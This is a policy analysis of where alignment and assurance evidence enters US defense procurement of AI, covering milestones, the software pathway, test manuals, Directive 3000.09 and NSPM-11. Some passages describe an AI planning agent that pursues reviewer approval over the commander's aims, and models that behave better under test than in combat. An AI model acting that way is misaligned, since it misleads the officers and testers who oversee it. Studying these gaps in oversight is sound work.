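# Where alignment and assurance evidence should enter defense procurement of AI systems

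## How armed forces buy and test AI systems, and what assurance evidence is

Defense procurement turns a military need into equipment or software that operating forces can use, and keeps it usable afterwards. In the United States, the buyer is the Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025. Its spending on artificial intelligence (AI) has grown quickly. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) puts the AI request for fiscal year 2025 at about $1.8 billion and the 2026 portfolio for AI and autonomous systems at $13.4 billion, though the second figure covers a wider category. Some of the newer software runs on frontier models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Google train for the commercial market and that DoD does not design.

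Frontier models are hard to buy the way an officer buys a truck, by listing what it must do and having an inspector check it against the list. Nobody can write down in advance everything a model will do, and its behavior depends partly on the objectives its training has given it. A buyer therefore needs assurance evidence, meaning grounds for confidence that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk. Alignment evidence is a narrower kind that covers which objectives a model pursues and whether it keeps to them under pressure or when its inputs suggest that nobody is observing it. Either kind is of little use to a buyer if it arrives when officials can no longer act on it, so the order of events in a purchase matters.

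### From need to retirement

In outline, a military organization identifies a need and writes it into a requirement document. DoD invites companies to compete and signs a contract with one or more of them. The contractor develops the system, and testers examine it, first during engineering and later with ordinary users. An official then approves it for fielding, which means giving it to operating forces to use. The system receives updates until DoD retires it.

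The Department of Defense instruction *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) sets out the stages for large hardware programs. It organizes them around three approvals, called Milestones A, B and C, which are granted by an official known as the milestone decision authority. A program begins with a validated statement of the missing capability and a study of alternative ways to supply it. At Milestone A the authority approves an acquisition strategy and lets the program work on its riskiest technologies, normally with several companies in competition. During that phase a requirements body validates the detailed requirement, and the authority then releases the request for proposals for full development. At Milestone B the authority commits the money for design and engineering. At Milestone C it approves production, at first in small numbers. A later review decides on full-rate production or,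 for an information system, full deployment. Sustainment and disposal follow.

In January 2026, the Joint Force Requirements Process replaced JCIDS, the older system for approving joint requirements, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The log lists no edition of the milestone instruction later than November 2021.

Testing has two stages. Developmental test takes place during design and engineering, is run by or for the program that builds the system, and compares the system with its specification and contract. In operational test, an independent agency gives the system to typical users in conditions as close to combat as it can arrange. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the traditional sequence for aircraft. A system that fails developmental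 test goes back to the engineers, and one that passes but then fails operational test goes back to developmental test. A system that passes both goes to the field, where a unit declares initial operating capability once it can use the system effectively. Full capability may take several more years. The committee judged that this sequence had worked well for most Air Force weapons over seventy years but fails for AI, because fielded models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and need continual retraining and retesting.

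### Software, and access to somebody else's model

Milestones suit products that engineers design once and factories then copy. The Department of Defense (DoD) has a separate pathway for software, the software acquisition pathway. *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) sets out its rules and divides it into two phases, planning and execution. During planning, an operational sponsor approves a short capability needs statement. The sponsor and the program manager also draw up a user agreement, which commits operational users to take part and settles who decides that a release is ready for deployment. The program also needs an acquisition strategy, a test strategy and a cost estimate. A decision authority checks that all of these are in place and then approves the program to enter execution.

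From there the pathway has no equivalent of Milestones B and C. Within a year of first committing funds, the team must show that its software is viable for operational use. After that it delivers new capability at least annually, and more often where it can. At least once a year, the sponsor and users assess whether the software is worth what it costs. Programs on the pathway do not count as major programs, however expensive they become. They send data to the Pentagon's acquisition office twice a year, but under the instruction the data are used to monitor the pathway and "will not be used for program oversight". The pathway spreads evidence over many small decisions, made at the lowest practical level, instead of gathering it for a few large ones as the milestone route does.

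The pathway is now the default for software. The Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* explains a directive that requires programs still in planning to use it. The directive also steers them toward commercial solutions openings (competitive calls for commercial technology) and other transactions (agreements that fall outside most ordinary procurement rules).

Yet the 2020 instruction describes the pathway as a way to acquire custom software developed for DoD. A frontier model is not custom software, and DoD buys access to it. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who leads AI adoption in DoD, described a "commercial-first approach" when announcing awards to frontier AI companies. Staff can now use a military version of ChatGPT for unclassified work on GenAI.mil, the department's shared platform. Fortune (2026) reported that their data stay inside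 that environment and are not used to train OpenAI's models. In May 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, signed agreements to deploy frontier AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop (2026).

The acquisition sequence is shorter when DoD buys access to a model. The company has already designed and trained the model for its commercial customers, so DoD has no Milestone A or B at which to shape it. DoD decides whether to sign the contract, which networks the model may run on, what work it may be used for, and later whether to renew. The company decides when to replace one version with the next, unless the contract limits that choice.

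Lugo and Davis contrast this licensed, platform-based pattern with AI that must run on equipment in forward positions or in space, where a program office has to integrate, verify and upgrade the model itself. Many purchases will fall in between, as when a program on the software pathway builds an application and licenses the model inside it. The Department of Defense instruction for the pathway requires the program manager to approve any commercial software not already in the program's intellectual property strategy before the program incorporates it. For that approval, the instruction calls for checking the license agreement against the strategy. The software's behavior falls under the test strategy, which is a separate document, and may well be examined at a different time.

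### Gates and reports

A decision point is a moment in a purchase when a named official can approve, change, delay or stop it. A gate is a decision point at which missing or bad evidence stops or narrows the program, for instance to fewer units or easier tasks. A report that the official may set aside does not create a gate, even if it describes serious problems.

On the milestone route, before a large program goes beyond its first small production run, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees operational testing and reports to Congress, must give an opinion on whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable. The program has to wait for this opinion, but the milestone authority, which the Department of Defense instruction calls the "sole and final decision authority", can proceed even if the opinion is negative. On the software pathway, DOT&E gives final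 approval to the test strategy for programs on its oversight list, and a program cannot enter execution without an approved strategy. After the tests, DOT&E assesses the results, and other officials decide what to do about them.

The milestone authority can also set evidence requirements in advance. When it releases the request for development proposals, the accompanying memorandum sets specific criteria for Milestone C, including test accomplishments. Officials cannot simply ignore a program's failure to meet one of these criteria, though presumably the official who set the criterion can also relax it. Statutory conditions are harder to waive, because the instruction allows waivers only where the statute does.

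Lugo and Davis traced two invented programs, an AI targeting aid and a conventional flight planner, through the planning phase of the software pathway and graded the guidance on five concerns. For the targeting aid, they found explicit support only in test planning. They found relevant guidance on managing the model over its life and on human oversight, but no decision gate or trigger to make a program act on it. The grades are one analyst's informed reading of the rules and do not measure how programs fare.

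### An agent for a brigade staff

A hypothetical example illustrates these distinctions. DoD buys an AI agent to help staff officers in an army brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, plan which units move where, when and by which road. The agent combines a commercial frontier model with software that gives it a memory of earlier planning sessions and tools for querying maps, unit status reports and logistics feeds. It controls no weapons and only proposes movements, which an officer accepts, alters or rejects.

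DoD is already buying such systems. On June 25, 2026, it announced Agent Network, a project under the CDAO and three combatant commands. MeriTalk reported that the network's human-supervised agents will support operational planning and "predictive targeting". In the press release quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), DoD promised that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. In the Department of War announcement, it also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The U.S. Army planned a division-scale trial of its new command-and-control software for July 2026, as that software moved to continuous delivery.

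A test of the brigade's agent could cover any of three levels, which Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*: the model; the agent, which is the model plus its memory, tools and control software; and the deployed system, which also includes other agents and the human operators. A company's tests of its model cover only the first level. They cannot show that the agent misreads a logistics feed, or that tired officers approve whatever it proposes. Testers call the exact version and configuration they tested the "test article". On this account, an agent that has accumulated three months of planning history is no longer the test article, even if nobody has updated anything.

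### The assurance case

Test results can inform a decision only once somebody explains how they bear on it. The usual way to do this is with an assurance case, which consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that the evidence supports the claims. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors worked in the CDAO's office, proposes one top-level claim for every military AI system: within its defined scope, and throughout its life, it will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. Narrower claims sit beneath that one. For the brigade's agent, one of them might read as follows:

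> The claim is that fewer than one in 500 of the agent's plans sends a vehicle over a bridge too weak to carry it. The evidence is that 2,000 plans made on exercise data contained no such error, and the argument is that the exercise data resemble the brigade's real maps and loads.

If a system's true error rate is *p* and the test runs are independent, the chance of seeing no error in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So 2,000 runs without an error give 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.15 percent, or one in 667.

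But the arithmetic covers only plans made under the test conditions. Applying it to any other plan assumes that the operation resembles the exercise, and more runs on the same exercise data would not strengthen that assumption. An enemy may have tampered with the maps, or the supplier may have replaced the model. Richard and colleagues regard the argument as the weak part of the case for agents in general, because a program can have proper claims and honest evidence, satisfy every process requirement, and still have no good reason to infer that a system will behave in the field as it did in testing.

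They also distinguish between testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Testing produces data, and evaluation judges the data against stated criteria. The decision to field weighs that judgment along with operational need, cost and schedule, and someone outside the test organization normally makes it. A commander can therefore be right to want the brigade's agent even if an evaluator correctly finds the case for it weak.

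### Reliable, robust, steerable, controllable

Since June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has required national security agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Assurance claims can address these four properties, but the memorandum's definitions are short.

- Reliability is the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
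- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed.

A tester of the brigade's agent would know roughly how to begin testing three of the four properties. For reliability, the tester has the agent produce many plans on familiar ground and counts the bad ones. For robustness, the tester removes half the status reports or feeds in a false map, then counts again. For controllability, the tester checks whether officers can see what the agent has done, stop it and undo the result.

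Steerability is different because its definition concerns objectives and what happens inside the system. Suppose that training has left one version of the agent pursuing the commander's aims and another pursuing whatever plan a reviewer is likely to approve. On every exercise with a competent reviewer, the two produce much the same plans and earn much the same scores, so counting good plans will not distinguish them. They behave differently when the reviewer is hurried or when a plan has a flaw that reviewers seldom catch. Showing that the developers have shaped the agent to pursue the given objectives therefore requires evidence about the agent's objectives, which is close to alignment evidence as defined above.

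The memorandum does not define "internal behavior", so a program manager could take steerability to mean only that the agent's plans change when its instructions change. That would be much easier to test, but it would make the word "internal" nearly redundant, because the memorandum already covers operation and outcomes under controllability. Even so, steerability only partly overlaps with alignment. The definition concerns an ability to shape behavior, which a developer might have and use badly, and the text does not mention how the agent behaves under pressure or when unobserved. The White House seems to regard the methods for achieving these properties as unfinished, since the memorandum directs agencies to prioritize research on technologies that enable all four properties and gives defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods.

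Existing military test practice offers little to draw on. From 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, Richard and colleagues extracted 240 test and evaluation practices and sorted them under eight headings: functional performance, non-functional performance, robustness, behavioral stability, differential performance, security, safety, and human-machine teaming. None of the headings covers the objectives a system pursues. Elsewhere in their analysis, they list stable objectives among the assumptions behind established test methods. The headings are the researchers' own, and classified programs may do more than public documents show. Still, most of this testing measures how well a system performs its task and how well that performance holds up, and it presupposes the stable objectives that evidence of steerability would have to establish.

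### The decision points the agent will meet

Suppose the brigade's agent goes through the software pathway, with a contractor building the application and a frontier company licensing the model. Somebody could approve, change, delay or stop it at the following points, listed in roughly chronological order.

| Moment | Who decides | What the decision settles |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Operational sponsor | Which planning tasks the agent should take on |
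| Choice of route | Decision authority | Whether the program uses the software pathway |
| Entry into execution | Decision authority, with DOT&E approving the test strategy if the program is on its oversight list | Whether strategy, test plans and budget suffice to start building |
| Competition and contract | Contracting officer | Which contractor, which model, and on what terms |
| Insertion of the model | Program manager | Whether a commercial model not in the original plan may go into the agent |
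| Network authorization | Authorizing official for security | Whether the agent may run on a military network |
| Developmental test | Program manager | Whether to fix, retest or move on |
| Operational test and release | Whoever holds that authority under the user agreement | Whether this version is ready for the brigade |
| Use in the brigade | Brigade commander | Which tasks the agent gets, and how closely officers check it |
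| Update | Program manager, or the supplier where the contract allows | Whether a new version replaces the tested one, and after what retesting |
| Yearly value assessment | Sponsor and users, then the decision authority | Whether the agent is worth further money, and in what form |
| Retirement | Sponsor and decision authority | When to withdraw the agent, and what becomes of its stored planning history |

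The table has no row for training the model. The company does this before the first of these moments, and again whenever it prepares a new version.

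## What the present rules ask for at each decision point

DoD's rules require some evidence about an AI system at most of the decision points listed above, but they seldom make the next step depend on what that evidence shows. The procedures DoD wrote specifically for testing AI in operation also do not cover the kind of model the brigade's agent uses.

### The requirement

In 2025, the Department of Defense ordered JCIDS, the former joint requirements process, abolished, but other rules do not yet reflect its replacement. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, still lists the JCIDS manual among the standards that an autonomous weapon must meet for safety and cyber survivability.

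The directive also shows how little anyone has to specify about the AI itself. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For the AI, the under secretary and the CDAO are to work out testable requirements that put DoD's five ethical principles into practice. Under those principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

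Two of the five principles bear directly on behavior. Reliable AI has "explicit, well-defined uses", and DoD tests it within those uses. A general-purpose model that helps with whatever a staff officer types will have trouble meeting the requirement for explicit, well-defined uses. Governable AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in ways they did not intend. Governability is close to what NSPM-11 calls controllability. None of the five principles concerns the objectives a model acquires in training.

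A sponsor who approves a requirement that omits the agent's objectives therefore breaks no rule. Testers take their measures largely from the requirement, so the omission carries forward into testing. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, describes developers retraining a model until it meets the performance metrics set in the requirements process. If no metric concerns the agent's objectives, training can end without anyone having examined those objectives.

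### Test plans and contract terms

A second manual, the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), governs the test plan. Every plan needs an "integrated decision support key", which is in effect a table. For each coming decision, it lists the criteria the system has to meet "before proceeding to the next acquisition or program decision" and the data that will show whether it meets them. For the brigade's agent, the key might set a maximum rate of impassable routes as a criterion for release to the first battalion.

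In principle, the key can make a decision depend on any evidence that testers know how to define. Nothing in the manual prevents a program from including a measure of how the agent behaves when its reviewer is hurried. But the manual describes the plan as an agreement between the program manager and the testers, who update it at each decision and after any major change to the program. They can therefore renegotiate a criterion that the program is about to miss. Outside control varies by program. The under secretary for research and engineering approves the developmental part of the plan for the largest programs under oversight and only advises on the others. DOT&E rules on departures from the manual, but only for programs on its own oversight list.

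The plan is also supposed to be ready early enough to shape the request for proposals and the contract. For AI, testers are to work with the program manager on contract terms that give testers access to the developer's computing environment, the training and validation data, the model's architecture and trained parameters, and the details of how the developer trained it. The Department of Defense manual on AI testing also requires the program manager to make sure testers get the data and models they need.

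Such terms suit a contractor that builds a model for DoD. But a company that sells access to a frontier model regards the parameters as among its most valuable secrets, and a program manager cannot provide parameters that the company never sold. The manual gives testers input into drafting the contract but no power to delay its signing.

### Developmental and operational test

DoD gives AI programs plenty of advice on developmental test but imposes few requirements. It issued a guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and another on autonomous systems that September, and the CDAO has also published test frameworks. The guidebooks advise the test team on method but cannot stop a program, and the program manager decides what to do about a poor result.

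According to Lugo and Davis, the CDAO's guidance supplies much that the core software rules lack. It covers how to set performance criteria for a system whose output varies from run to run, how to map the conditions in which the system works, and what else to evaluate in an AI system. As they describe it, the guidance deals with performance, so a team could follow all of it with the brigade's agent and still not know whether the agent pursues the commander's aims or the reviewer's approval.

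The most detailed binding procedures are in the AI test manual, which took effect in December 2024. It is a serious attempt to deal with behavior that nobody can specify in advance. Testers use an independent set of test data that the developers never see. Some of it resembles the training data, and some is deliberately different or contains errors. They test the model inside the complete system, with its users, and check whether those users can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves oddly. They also attack it with poisoned data and inputs designed to fool it. They have to characterize "emergent behavior", which the manual defines as unexpected behavior that arises from the interaction of simple components and that nobody explicitly programmed.

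The manual also covers the period after fielding. The program manager must set criteria that will trigger new operational tests once the system is in use. The testers must support monitoring of the fielded system, including the means to go back to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem.

The procedures include no test of which objectives a model pursues, whether it misleads its testers or whether it behaves differently under test. The glossary's entry on evasion mentions deception, but only deception of the AI by someone else. The manual takes objectives for granted by defining AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Withholding test data from developers keeps them from training a model on the answers, but it does not help if the model can infer from the inputs that the exercise is not a real operation.

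In any case the manual does not apply to the brigade's agent. It excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature, and it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. A frontier language model is generative AI, and companies train such models partly by reinforcement learning, so it falls outside on two counts. (The drafting is untidy. The same manual requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, which are a failing of generative models.)

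The agent must still be tested despite the exclusion. The Department of Defense manual on test plans applies to systems bought on any acquisition pathway and makes no exception for generative AI. For the AI-specific aspects of effectiveness, suitability and survivability, however, it refers testers to the AI manual "as applicable". A team testing the brigade's agent has to show that the agent is effective and suitable, but has no binding AI procedure for doing so.

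### Statutory gates and waivable ones

Nearly all the conditions so far come from DoD's own documents, and DoD officials can grant exceptions to them. Congress has set a few others by law. The best known, section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code, requires a major program to wait for its operational test and DOT&E's report before it goes beyond low-rate production.

This bar restricts only production, and it lets a program proceed after a bad result. DoD can still put a system into operation before the production decision. DOT&E must then report to Congress as soon as practicable, but by that time troops may already depend on the system. The bar also does not apply to programs on the software pathway, which do not count as major. A license for a hosted model involves no production run to hold back.

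The main conditions differ in who can set them aside:

| Condition | Source | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed operational test before full-rate production | Statute, for major programs | Congress, by changing the law |
| Live-fire tests of survivability or lethality before full-rate production | Statute, for covered systems | The Secretary of Defense, by certifying to Congress that the tests would be unreasonably expensive and impractical |
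| Senior approval of an autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary of Defense, for urgent military need |
| Criteria tied to the next decision | The program's test plan | The officials who agree and approve the plan |
| AI test procedures | AI test manual | DOT&E, for programs on its oversight list |

Neither statutory condition is likely to affect the brigade's agent. DoD policy will bind it, along with whatever the program has put into its own plan and contract.

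### How the software pathway scores

The statutory bar doesn't apply to the agent because it is on the software pathway, so the guidance for that pathway matters a good deal. Lugo and Davis compared the conventional flight planner with their AI targeting aid to separate problems specific to AI from problems common to all software. They took both programs through five planning episodes, such as negotiating data rights and designing the tests. For each, they recorded which planning documents the rules require and what a team has to put in them.

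They rated guidance as explicit if it contained a direct mandate, an assigned role, a decision trigger or a specific content requirement. Guidance was partial if it was relevant but too vague for programs to apply consistently, and absent if a program had nothing meaningful to go on at that decision point. The targeting aid fared as follows:

| Concern | Rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | Minimum content on where training data came from, how well people labeled it and which version the program used |
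| Assurance and testing | Explicit | The AI-specific content is in CDAO guidance, outside the core rules |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model weights and configuration |
| Lifecycle management | Partial | Triggers for detecting drift, retraining and renewed authorization |
| Human oversight | Partial | A review gate or standard decision criterion |

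Lugo and Davis rated no concern as absent. For the flight planner, they judged the existing guidance generally sufficient on all five concerns. This comparison suggests that the gaps come from applying software rules to a system that learns, and that better rules for software in general would not close them.

The grades are affected by one document they left out and one they included. Their list of governing documents, a snapshot from November 2025, omits the AI test manual. That manual would cover a targeting aid trained on labeled images, and it requires a program to set criteria for retesting after fielding. The gap in lifecycle management may therefore be smaller than they found, although the manual leaves the thresholds to each program. They may also give the guidance too much credit for its provisions on monitoring and updates after the contract award. Those provisions come from M-25-22,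 a White House budget office memorandum on buying AI that exempts national security systems, and a targeting aid is almost certainly one.

Lugo and Davis propose an AI sub-path within the software pathway, alongside the existing ones for applications and embedded software. A program using it would have to add an annex on training and evaluation data to its data strategy, and its support plan would have to define what triggers monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed authorization. Release records and human oversight would also become mandatory content, and DoD would collect lessons from programs at fixed review points. These changes would let a decision authority refuse to approve a plan that lacked the required content. At present, much of the advice is scattered across supplementary documents that a program office may never open. A program could adopt every proposal and have a complete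 record of which model it was running, but no evidence about the model's objectives, which the proposals do not cover.

### Two reviews for autonomous weapons

The strictest gate in DoD policy for AI applies to a small class of weapons. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* traces the policy to November 2012, and the current text dates from January 2023.

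Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. For major programs, formal development begins at Milestone B. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The directive's flow chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system" if they do not approve.

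The first review mostly covers design and plans. Reviewers verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also verify that the weapon will complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, and will break off or request operator input if it cannot. The design must account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and must minimize failures and their consequences. The program also needs adequate test plans, a plan for meeting the ethical principles and a preliminary legal review.

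At the second review, the program has to show results from tests of the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. The tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior discovered later. Commanders and operators must have shown that they can exercise the required judgment with the actual controls, doctrine and training. The reviewers check that somebody will monitor the weapon for changes in its environment, data and use, and that the legal review is complete.

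These criteria come closer to alignment than anything in the test manuals because they compare what the weapon does with what its commander intended. However, they assess only observable behavior. Testers must analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", but no criterion concerns the objectives a model has learned or the possibility that it behaves better under test than in combat. This omission hardly matters for a missile that recognizes the shape of a ship, but it would matter more for a weapon that uses a general-purpose model to choose among its targets.

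A weapon must go through both reviews again if changes in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Smaller changes after initial operational testing require only enough testing to show that critical safety features have not degraded. The directive gives no numerical threshold, so someone has to judge which kind of change a new model version is. A standing working group can advise the services on whether a weapon needs review.

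### Which systems escape

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack by engaging objects and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way
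- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

Exempt systems must still undergo the directive's testing, and the program should document why it believes an exemption applies. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or any system that is not a weapon. Its definition of fielding also excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so a unit can try out an autonomous weapon in an exercise before the second review.

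The brigade's agent is outside the directive because it is not a weapon system. An AI tool that suggests targets for an officer to choose from is barely more likely to be reviewed. If it counts as part of a weapon at all, the weapon is semi-autonomous, and so exempt from senior review, as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of target. The exemption depends on a person making a real choice, but the directive relies on the intended design to establish this and has no test for how often the officer merely accepts the first suggestion. Under the present definitions, the software that most influences who gets attacked can therefore go without senior review entirely. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that DoD should treat the chain of software from detecting a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right, which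 would require a new definition.

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator to be in the loop whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities. It sets out how DoD may approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further input from an operator, provided that people exercised appropriate judgment at some stage. DoD has been unclear about this. In June 2026 an official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses such capabilities.

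When there is an urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The provision sets no time limit and requires no substitute evidence. It covers the approvals and their criteria but not the directive's section on testing, so a weapon whose reviews are waived should still be tested. However, no official at the review level has to look at the results before the weapon is fielded.

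No one outside DoD knows how often these reviews have stopped a weapon. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process or would. The rules allow the reviews to block a weapon, but it is hard to judge whether they work that way in practice while both approvals and refusals stay secret.

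### Rules under revision

Much of this may soon change. NSPM-11, which the president signed on June 5, 2026, gave DoD 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must be consistent with the memorandum's policy, including the four properties it requires of AI. If the update includes steerability as the memorandum defines it, senior reviewers will have to consider a weapon's "internal behavior" for the first time.

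The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for more limited changes to the definitions. There was no public sign of a new text by early December, three months after the deadline, although DoD could have finished one without releasing it, so the January 2023 version is the best available guide to the rule.

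DoD is creating a new command that may buy such weapons itself. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that its planners intend to confer with Congress by the end of December on the command's acquisition authorities and to have it in initial operation by October 2027. According to the planners' memo, if Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Directive 3000.09 already covers combatant commands, so the new one would be subject to the two reviews in whatever form they take after the update.

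The standard test methods were due on October 3. Under the White House memorandum, defense and intelligence officials submit them to two White House officials for review before any publication. The methods may be classified, and they are to be published only "where appropriate". They could therefore be complete and in use without the public knowing, and the public record does not make clear whether officials met the deadline. The four properties cannot be enforced in a purchase until testers have an agreed way to measure them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* likewise argues that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it.

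The memorandum's other deadlines served competing aims. By October 3, DoD also had to revise its procurement processes to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. A general policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, was due a month earlier. The memorandum immediately rescinded its predecessor, National Security Memorandum-25, so agencies spent at least part of 2026 waiting for replacement rules.

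Congress has moved more slowly but asked for something more specific. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 orders DoD to set up a cross-functional team on AI models and to have a department-wide framework for assessing them by June 2027. The framework must cover models DoD already uses and those it is considering. It would give program offices a common way to assess the model itself, which none of the test manuals provides for generative AI. It will become a gate only if someone makes a contract or release conditional on the result. Further legislation may follow, since a Senate panel has approved new rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

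The United Kingdom's Joint Service Publication 936 covers AI across the armed forces and the defence ministry, so it applies to planning agents as well as weapons. The standard in version 1.1, of November 2024, is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Wider British doctrine explains this as meaningful human control through involvement suited to the context. "Appropriate" is as open to interpretation here as in the American directive. But a British program manager buying the brigade's agent would have to work out what the word meant for that agent, while Directive 3000.09 does not require an American manager to do so.

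## The case for fielding quickly and learning from use

DoD's present leaders worry less about gaps in these rules than about how long it takes to satisfy them, and they want most of the evidence about an AI system to come from its users. The Department of War (2026) made this view policy on January 9, in an AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth addressed to the Pentagon's senior leaders and commanders. Hegseth told them that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment, which may refer to agreement among Pentagon offices as much as to a model's objectives, but either meaning puts the burden of proof on those who want to wait.

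### Why waiting counts as a risk

Commercial models change quickly. If a supplier releases a new one every four months, a version that DoD tests for a year is three releases old when a brigade gets it, and it still has any faults the supplier has fixed since. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in mid-2026 that authorizing software to run on a military network can take up to two years (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Keeping the old model therefore has its own dangers, especially if newer models are, in the words of Hegseth's strategy, "smarter and more robust every day".

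The delay does more harm when rivals are fielding AI of their own. In NSPM-11, the White House complained that competitors kept building and using military AI while American bureaucracy slowed adoption. If the advantage goes to whoever learns faster, an army that fields a mediocre planning tool now and corrects it every month may overtake one that waits two years for a good one.

Real users also find faults that testers miss, partly because there are so many users. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the number of people using AI in the department grew from 80,000 in December 2025, when GenAI.mil opened, to 1.5 million in June. If only a tenth of them sent one request a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests would occur more than once a day on average. A test of 2,000 requests would have about a 2 percent chance of finding it. Users also work with odd files, bad habits and real deadlines,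 which test designers have to imagine.

The argument from numbers is much weaker for the brigade's agent. A staff that makes 20 plans a day needs 100 days to produce 2,000 plans, which testers can run in less than a day. Use also reveals only the faults that people notice. Soldiers in a convoy will notice if the planned route crosses a bridge that can't carry their vehicles, but a reviewer may never notice that an agent has learned to write whatever the reviewer approves.

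Finally, supporters of quick fielding argue that past review kept useful tools from troops without protecting them. The Defense Innovation Board (2019), a panel that advises DoD, judged that slow software delivery "exposes warfighters to unacceptable risk". Hegseth has since called barriers in testing, contracting and network authorization "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, called access to these AI systems "long overdue" in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

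But Stanley's two years are for network authorization, which is a security review. That delay is a good reason to speed up the review, but it gives little evidence of how long tests of a model's behavior take or what they catch.

### What the January strategy changed

Hegseth ordered the CDAO to set a schedule with suppliers that lets DoD field each new model within 30 days of its public release. This is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models, so a company that cannot deliver to military networks that fast is at a disadvantage before anyone compares the models. The order requires DoD to be able to deploy a model within 30 days, but does not oblige a program to accept a version that has failed its tests. A manager whose superiors measure speed may still find it hard to refuse one.

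The strategy also has the under secretary for research and engineering set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly. The board can waive any requirement that does not come from statute and can escalate other obstacles. It therefore cannot waive the statutory test conditions, or presumably a presidential memorandum such as NSPM-11. But it can waive nearly every test condition on the brigade's agent, since those are DoD policy. The same under secretary also approves some test plans and reviews autonomous weapons, so one office both sets evidence requirements and runs the board that can waive them.

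Only Congress can remove the statutory conditions, and it has shown some sympathy for fielding AI quickly. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of which aim to speed up adoption.

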